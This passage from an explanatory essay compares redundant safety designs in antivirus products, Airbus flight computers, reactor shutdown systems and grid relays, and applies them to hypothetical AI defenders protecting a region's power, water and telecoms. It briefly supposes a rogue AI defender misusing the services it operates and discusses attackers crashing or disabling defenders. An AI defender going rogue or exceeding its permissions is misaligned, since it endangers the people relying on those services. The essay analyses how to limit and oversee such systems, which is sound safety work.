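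The engines' misses were also far from independent. If they had been independent, two engines that each missed less than 0.6% would together have missed less than 0.004%. Ten pairs of strong engines missed between 0.1% and 1%, at least 25 times as much. As in the experiments on programs and AI models, a second system often helped, but much less than it would have if failures were independent.

Updates sometimes made the engines worse. One engine detected 586 of the samples and later missed them. In one example, two engines each kept gaining and losing the ability to detect the same sample, but both missed it on the same day only once. A second engine can therefore cover for a bad update to the first, as long as the two companies don't make the same mistake at the same time.

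Gashi and colleagues suggested that companies may have withdrawn some patterns because they raised false alarms on harmless files. The study couldn't measure false alarms because every sample was malicious, but a pair of engines in which either can raise the alarm would produce the false alarms of both.

The researchers didn't test the opposite rule, under which both engines must agree, but their figures for single engines limit how much malware it could have missed. The two engines with the lowest miss rates missed 0.027% and 0.045%. Together they would have missed at most 0.027% if either could raise the alarm, and between 0.045% and 0.072% if both had to agree. Requiring agreement would therefore have let through little extra malware with two engines this good, but much more if one engine were weak.

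Detection depends heavily on how many engines must agree to raise an alarm. No sample got past all 32 engines, so an alarm triggered by any one of them would have missed nothing. But at most one sample was caught consistently by all 32, so a rule requiring them all to agree would have failed at least once on nearly every sample. The best rule between these extremes depends on the rate of false alarms, as in the earlier calculations for defenders.

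These results are old and cover only self-spreading malware. The study tested only the part of each product that recognises known files. It also contained fewer distinct threats than the number of samples suggests. Of the 1,599 samples, 1,054 appeared only once and were probably variants of other malware, and the researchers could group them into 81 families. VirusTotal also sends all the companies samples that many engines miss, which helps each company improve but may make their products more alike. Nobody in the study designed malware to get past a particular pair.

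### Deep and shallow access on the same machine

The antivirus results support having two products check each machine. But if both have kernel drivers, either can crash it, so adding a second product can cause more crashes even as it catches more malware.

Suppose each maker has a 2% chance per year of releasing an update that crashes every machine where its product has deep access. Also suppose that the makers' mistakes are independent, and that a product with shallow access can crash only itself.

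| Arrangement of products 1 and 2 | Chance that at least half the machines crash | Chance that all crash | Products checking each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 deep on all machines | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Each deep on half the machines | 4% | 0.04% | 1 |
| Both deep on all machines | 4% | 4% | 2 |
| Each deep on half and shallow on the other half | 4% | 0.04% | 2 |

The last arrangement has a second product check every machine without adding any crashes, although that product can monitor less than it could from the kernel. The second product doesn't have to run on the machine. In CloudAV, which Gashi and colleagues describe, computers send suspicious files to a central service that runs several engines.

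A region could organise layout C in a similar way. Defender 1 would operate the power grid and only watch the water works, defender 2 would operate the water works and only watch telecoms, and so on round the ring. Every service would still have AIs from two makers looking for attacks, but a rogue defender could operate only one service instead of two. But the region would lose the automatic backup. If defender 1 went silent, defender 4 could warn the engineers about an attack on the grid but could not stop it.

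Unlike shallower access, using varied products doesn't by itself reduce what a defender can see or stop, but it can lower protection if the region has to buy a poor product to get variety. If half the machines run an engine that misses 0.03% of malware and the other half run one that misses 5%, about 2.5% gets through on average.

Divided protection also needs someone to monitor the whole system. In November 2026 the Bulgarian government announced that it had removed spies who had been in its networks for at least five years. Cimpanu reports that officials blamed fragmented networks and the lack of a single monitoring platform. An organisation with only one security product could have the same problem, so the case is evidence about gaps in coverage and doesn't count against using a variety of products.

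Moving security software out of the kernel is useful because Windows can keep running when the software crashes. A region can isolate its AI defender's software too, but if the power grid's controls wait for the defender to approve every command, they will still stop working when it crashes. If the controls carry on without approval, attackers have a reason to crash the defender first, just as criminals use EDR killers to disable security software.

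The region could decide this separately for each kind of command. Routine adjustments that keep the supply stable could continue without the defender, while a remote command to disconnect a hospital could wait for an engineer.

Isolation does much less about wrong actions, because a defender that disconnects a healthy substation is using a permission its job requires.

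## Divided protection in aircraft, reactors and power grids

Airliners, nuclear reactors and power grids rely on automatic systems with enough control to do great harm. A flight computer can push an aircraft into a dive, and a protective relay can disconnect a healthy power line. In all three industries, engineers divided the job among several devices, usually of more than one design, and limited each device's permissions. These devices have been in service for decades, so there is an operating record to examine, which AI defenders don't yet have.

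### Airbus flight controls

On an Airbus A320, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, reduce lift. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) do most of this work. Only the ELACs can move the ailerons and only the SECs can move the spoilers, but both types can move the elevators. An A320 that loses both ELACs can still pitch with its elevators and roll with its spoilers.

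In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris describe each of these computers as two computers side by side, with different software. The command channel works out the orders, and the monitoring channel checks them and can only cut them off. If the two disagree by much, the computer disconnects itself, and another, already running on standby, takes over almost at once. On the larger A340-600, a primary computer called PRIM1 normally controls pitch. If it drops out, control passes to PRIM2, then to a secondary computer, then to another. Any one of the four can fly the aircraft. Three would meet the safety targets, and Airbus added the fourth so airlines can take off with one broken.

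This design combines the two agreement rules considered for layout C, the ring in which every service has two defenders. Both halves of a computer must agree before it acts, but any one computer can act alone. Suppose each half judges a situation wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others. With two such computers, a wrong action requires both halves of one computer to be wrong, which happens about 0.02% of the time. A missed action requires both computers to drop out, which happens about 0.04% of the time. Two single defenders can reduce one of these errors to about 0.01%, but the other then rises to about 2%. A region that copied Airbus would need twice as many AIs, though half of them would need permission only to block their partner.

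Airbus also deliberately gives the primary and secondary computers different processors, software and tools for generating code. The secondary computers are simpler. For example, they lack the protections that stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. Traverse and his co-authors think this simplicity makes them more robust.

Keeping the design teams apart was not enough, because as the number of chip suppliers shrank, two teams choosing parts independently became more likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams agree to use different parts. The makers of AI defenders might likewise have to tell one another which base model they use, which is awkward between competitors.

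The differences have proved useful at least twice. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs overheated because one batch contained a component that didn't tolerate the specified temperatures. On one A340 flight, an odd fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. A third ELAC or a fourth primary computer would probably have been little help.

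A worse case followed in June 2020, when an A330 touched down in Taipei and lost all three primary computers almost simultaneously. According to Aviation Safety Network's summary of the Taiwanese investigators' findings, the two halves of each computer were running slightly out of step while the pilot was pressing the rudder pedals, so they calculated different rudder orders. The first computer's self-check treated the difference as a fault and shut the computer down. Control passed to the second and then the third, which were also out of step and shut down for the same reason. The aircraft lost its thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

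A safeguard against wrong actions had prevented a necessary one, and the automatic handover passed the failure from one identical computer to the next. The secondary computers didn't restore the lost braking functions because they were simpler. If a region has only a basic backup for its AI defenders, its operators should expect the same limitation and decide beforehand which functions they can do without.

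Standby computers also can't help with a bad command that the active computer's own monitor lets through. In October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down in cruise. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and the preliminary assessment pointed to an elevator aileron computer (ELAC). According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, the aircraft had the newest ELAC software, and restoring the previous version removes the risk. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that European regulators gave airlines until 30 November to make the change or ground the aircraft. Thousands of aircraft needed the same repair in the same week, even though each had two kinds of computer on board.

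Traverse (2026), one of the Airbus engineers, sketches how AI might fit into this tradition as an adviser that crews use often, a virtual co-pilot that they need rarely, and a "savior" for extreme emergencies. In these slides from May 2026, titled *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse suggests limiting what the co-pilot may do and, with a question mark, giving it a vote.

### A reactor's second shutdown system

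A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron levels, and stops the nuclear reaction if they cross a limit. Usually, several identical sets of sensors and electronics vote on whether to stop it. This protects against broken parts but not against a mistake in the design they share, so many reactors have a second system that works differently.

Canada's CANDU reactors divide protection between two shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor from above, and the other uses gas pressure to inject a neutron-absorbing liquid from the side. Each has its own sensors and logic, and each can stop the reaction alone. At Sizewell B in Britain, the primary protection system runs on computers, while the secondary system uses magnetic logic circuits and no software.

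The two systems don't communicate with each other. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, 1999) describes such designs, in which each channel takes in its own plant data and can trigger a shutdown by itself. Letting either defender act alone suits reactors because an unnecessary shutdown costs money but is normally safe. A region has no equivalent safe shutdown, because cutting the power might stop an attack on the grid, but hospitals and waterworks need that power.

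Having such a safe action also reduces the number of programs needed for protection. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a pair of programs that shuts the plant down whenever the two disagree, so the pair is unsafe only if both contain faults. If each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, both contain faults 1% of the time. Three programs that must keep a plant running by majority vote lack a fault-free majority 2.8% of the time. The pair is safer with one program fewer, but only because it can shut the plant down when its programs disagree.

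Regulators differ in how much credit they give the second system. Britain's nuclear regulator starts by limiting the credit for the first. Under its published safety principles, it generally won't accept a claim that a single system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, however many identical parts the system contains, because a common-mode failure could disable them all. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. A plant that needs greater reliability must have a second, different system.

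Canada's regulator has traditionally expected each CANDU shutdown system to be unavailable no more than one-thousandth of the time. If a tenth of each system's failures came from a shared cause, both would be unavailable at the same time about one ten-thousandth of the time, a hundred times more than if their failures were independent. One system uses rods and the other uses liquid, which makes a shared cause less likely, but someone still has to argue that it is rare enough.

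The US regulator's approach to digital protection avoids much of this argument. Under its traditional form, designers assume that a software fault has disabled the main system completely, then show that a different means would keep the release of radiation within limits. They don't need to estimate how often the two would fail together. A region could likewise assume that every defender built on one AI model has failed, and check whether what remains would keep the hospitals open. It could do this without knowing the share of common failures, which nobody has measured for AI defenders.

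In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for British nuclear operators, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) found no statistical basis for ranking the many ways to make two programs differ. A method that worked for one product in an experiment may not work for the next. They recommended starting with separate development, then adding any measure that is cheap and has no obvious drawback. They also agreed that differences in high-level design are likely to be worth more than, say, writing one program in C and the other in assembly language.

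Experiments with reactor software suggest why. According to Bishop, a German project with three programs found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed about nine in ten of the programmers' own faults but only two of the 12 from the specification, which left specification faults as 10 of the 18 that remained. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program, and every fault found by comparing the programs came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements.

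A follow-up to that project turned up a less obvious cause of joint failure, known as error masking. A protection program orders a shutdown if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake about one condition therefore makes no difference while another condition also calls for a shutdown. Suppose two programs independently misjudge the same condition with probabilities a and b, and that no other condition calls for a shutdown in a share P of cases. The programs then fail with probabilities aP and bP, and they fail together with probability abP. Compared with the rate under independence, that is:

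abP / (aP × bP) = 1 / P

If P is 10%, the programs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts, even though their mistakes are unrelated. AI defenders would probably behave similarly. A defender that misjudges one sign of an attack has four more chances to catch it if the attack leaves five separate signs, but none if it leaves only one.

### Relays and their zones

When lightning or a fallen tree short-circuits a power line, a device called a relay has to detect the fault and open circuit breakers at the ends of the line, often within a tenth of a second. A relay is normally wired only to its own breakers, so even if it malfunctions, it can't directly switch off a distant city.

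Engineers overlap the zones that relays protect so that no equipment is left between them. The boundaries usually lie at the breakers, and the current sensors for two neighbouring zones sit on opposite sides of each breaker, so both zones include it. On important lines, two relays protect the same zone, and either can open the breakers. The two relays often come from different makers or use different detection methods.

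Neighbouring relays provide another layer of backup. A common type, the distance relay, divides the voltage on a line by the current to get a resistance-like quantity in ohms. A short circuit nearby gives a low figure and one further away gives a higher figure, so the relay can estimate how far away the fault is. Typical settings look like this:

| Zone | What it covers | Wait before opening the breaker |
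|---|---|---|
| 1 | About the first 80% of the relay's own line | None |
| 2 | The rest of that line and the start of the next | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | All of the next line | A second or more |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay disconnect the line for a fault on the next one. The relay at the far end responds immediately to faults in the last stretch.

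Suppose a tree falls on the middle of line 2. The relays on line 2 should open its breakers at once. The relay on line 1 also detects the fault, in its zone 3, and starts its timer. If line 2's relays work, the fault disappears and the timer resets. If they don't, the relay on line 1 opens its own breaker a second later, which clears the fault but cuts power to more customers than necessary. The backup relay never needs permission to operate the other relays' breakers, so this design avoids the problem of granting emergency access during an attack.

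Of the three designs, grid protection comes closest to layout C. Each device has permission to act on a small area, the areas overlap, and products from two manufacturers may protect the same line. The relays coordinate with almost no negotiation because engineers calculated their reaches and waiting times months or years earlier, using information about the whole network. Some relays exchange signals with the far end of their line, but these are usually measurements or simple messages such as "the fault is in my direction", and the response to each is also fixed in advance. Teams of AI agents, by contrast, needed about eight rounds of conversation to finish their tasks.

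Relays can work without communicating because local voltage and current contain nearly all the information they need. In the earlier example of the four innocent-looking maintenance bookings, no defender would have such local evidence. Fixed relay settings also suit only the grid they were calculated for, and become unsuitable as it changes.

### How often relays get it wrong

Grid operators use the term "misoperation" when a protection system fails to act, acts too slowly or acts unnecessarily, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains. NERC, which sets standards for the North American grid, reports 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 protection system operations in 2024 in its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). The misoperation rate was 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020.

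Rates varied from about 4% in Texas to 12% in the northeast, where flooding and repeated errors by the same unrepaired equipment raised the rate. More recent regional figures suggest little change. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects about 6% for a central region in 2025, similar to the year before.

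Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common kind of misoperation, so these percentages don't mean that relays miss one short circuit in eighteen. Unnecessary trips are to be expected when any of several relays can open a breaker, and they are usually acceptable because the grid can normally lose a line without anyone losing power.

Most of the errors come from people or worn-out equipment. In the western grid, incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in 2024 and failed relays another 14%, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). When engineers fix coordination in advance instead of during an emergency, they can make mistakes that stay hidden for years, until a fault or a heavy load exposes them.

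An unnecessary trip can do much more damage when the grid is already under strain. NERC counted 60 significant transmission events in 2024, and 34 of them involved misoperations. The misoperations didn't necessarily cause those events, but Oak Ridge notes that such errors have made most cascading blackouts worse.

The blackout of November 1965 began when a backup relay in Ontario disconnected a healthy line. The relay was set to trip well below what the line could carry, and demand had grown until the flow of power on an ordinary evening reached that setting. The power shifted to four parallel lines, which disconnected within seconds, and about 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost their supply, although nobody had made a mistake that evening. An AI defender with a fixed rule for what counts as abnormal could similarly fail as the region around it changes.

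### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Air traffic has two protections against collisions. Controllers on the ground use radar to keep aircraft apart. If that fails, an onboard system called TCAS warns the crews less than a minute before a possible collision and tells one to climb and the other to descend. The two aircraft's units exchange signals so that their instructions are opposite, and if both select the same direction, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identity codes determines which one reverses.

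On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, the controller in Zurich noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided just below 35,000 feet, killing everyone on board.

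Either protection would probably have prevented the collision by itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. Each protection gave reasonable advice, but together they produced a collision. Probability models of redundancy assume that a second system at worst fails to help, so they leave out cases where two correct responses cancel out.

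The controller was handling two workstations alone that night because a colleague was resting, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. They had no authority over the aircraft themselves, much like an AI defender that is allowed to read a service's data but not act on it.

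A single overseer with radar, TCAS data and authority over both aircraft would have prevented the conflicting instructions, and might have separated the aircraft several minutes earlier. But if that overseer had been the Zurich controller, with no TCAS as a backup, nothing would have caught the next lapse of attention. An automatic overseer would not get tired, but one software fault or false radar track could send every aircraft in the area the wrong way. TCAS is valuable largely because it does not depend on the radar, telephones or staffing in Zurich.

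The investigators found that the rules on conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, the international rules were changed to make clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. The change kept both controllers and TCAS as protections and added no burden in flight. A crew must now follow a mistaken TCAS instruction even when the controller knows better, but with seconds left, a rule that is occasionally wrong is safer than two people guessing which rule the other is following.

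A region could rank its defenders in a similar way. Requiring both to agree blocks contradictory commands to one service, but it doesn't prevent conflicts between services. For example, one defender might move the hospitals onto grid power just as another isolates the substation that feeds them. The region has to set the ranking before an attack, and it should look for gaps without waiting for a disaster. A similar conflict between a controller and TCAS nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide in January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen.

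### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Too many protections acted at Überlingen, whereas in the following year's blackout, nobody in Ohio acted for most of an afternoon. The joint US and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout published its final report in 2004.

FirstEnergy, the utility around Cleveland and Akron, lost its alarm software at 2:14 pm. Its operators didn't know, and took the silence to mean nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three of its high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees. MISO, the organisation responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's part of the grid, had a program that calculated the state of the whole network. Somebody had stopped its automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to restart them, and the program lacked accurate data for most of the afternoon. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, and PJM, the organisation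 that oversaw it, each had their own view of some of the trouble. People phoned FirstEnergy with reports that didn't match its screens. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for a problem near their common boundary.

The surviving lines carried more and more current, and the voltage sagged. Both changes lower the impedance that a distance relay calculates by dividing voltage by current. On a 345-kilovolt line, each wire is at about 200,000 volts relative to the ground, so at 1,000 amps the relay calculates 200 ohms. If the current rises to 2,500 amps and the voltage sags to 180,000, the result is 72 ohms. A relay whose zone 3 extends to 80 ohms will treat this as a distant short circuit, wait about a second and disconnect a healthy line.

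This is roughly what happened to the Sammis–Star line just before 4:06 pm. Its relay disconnected the line, as engineers had set it to do, and the power moved to other lines. Their relays then measured high currents and low voltages and disconnected those lines too. By protecting individual lines, the relays spread the outage across the network. By 4:13 pm the cascade was essentially over, and about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states had no electricity.

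A single overseer with accurate data would have known within seconds that the first line had failed, and could have calculated the effect of losing the next one. It would also have needed authority to act. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the blackout, which cut off about 61,800 megawatts. No neighbour had the authority to black out part of Cleveland, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that they should.

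But an overseer able to cut off Cleveland could also cut off Cleveland, Detroit or New York by mistake. It would also have had to rely on FirstEnergy's data, or on a program like the one that MISO forgot to restart. For 2024, NERC recorded 42 significant failures of control-room computer systems, including 27 in which operators lost all ability to monitor or control the grid. One happened after somebody misconfigured a replacement clock, and others involved an expired software licence or a broken link between control centres.

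None of those 42 failures caused a loss of generation, lines or customers' supply. Relays and power stations can work without instructions from the control room, so the grid could keep running while technicians fixed the computers. If relays had needed an overseer's approval to open a breaker, a short circuit during any of the 27 complete losses could have become a serious accident.

Many grid operators have extended their computer models to cover neighbouring grids, and NERC reports that this has increased the risk of bad data and communication problems that stop the models from working. Ten of the 2024 failures affected these models, compared with six in 2023, mostly because of the parts that represent other operators' equipment.

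The reforms after 2003 made reliability standards mandatory in the United States but didn't create one overseer for the continent. Regional coordinators must now monitor a wide area of the grid and can order utilities to act, while the utilities still operate the breakers. Relays on important lines must be set to let the lines carry 150% of their rated current without tripping, even at reduced voltage. A region with AI defenders could copy both the coordinators and the relay rules. Its coordinator could order defenders to act but would hold no credentials itself, and local limits would keep defenders from mistaking strain for attack.

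### Accidents and attackers

The statistics behind these designs are far better than anything available for AI defenders, but even they can't show that the worst failures are rare enough. Regulators want catastrophic failures of flight controls to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The Airbus family had flown more than 40 million hours when Traverse and colleagues wrote. Even with no catastrophic failures in that time, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 75 per billion hours. The remaining evidence has to come from analysis and from how engineers build and test the system.

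Grid relays in North America operate nearly 20,000 times a year, so engineers can tell whether a change in settings helped. But a region's AI defenders might face only a handful of serious attacks a year, each different from the last. Developers would also replace the models every few months, while the basic layout of the A320's computers has stayed much the same since 1988.

Most of the threats in this record were also accidental. A short circuit follows the same physical laws every time, so engineers can calculate a relay's waiting time years ahead. Attackers, however, study the relay settings. The security company ESET found that the malware used against Kyiv's grid in December 2016 included a tool for disabling a common type of protective relay. An attacker can also make relays respond to a fault that isn't there, for instance by overloading lines until healthy ones disconnect.

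Some of these protections work the same way against accidents and attacks. A relay without wiring to a distant breaker can't open it, whether the relay is broken or hijacked. A simple backup on a different processor has fewer faults for anyone to find. Traverse and colleagues considered their measures against accidental faults a valuable addition to ordinary security against malicious ones. Waiting times and fixed priorities transfer less well to deliberate attacks, because they are safe partly because nobody exploits them. An attacker who knew that the power defender always yields to the hospitals' defender would attack the hospitals' defender first.
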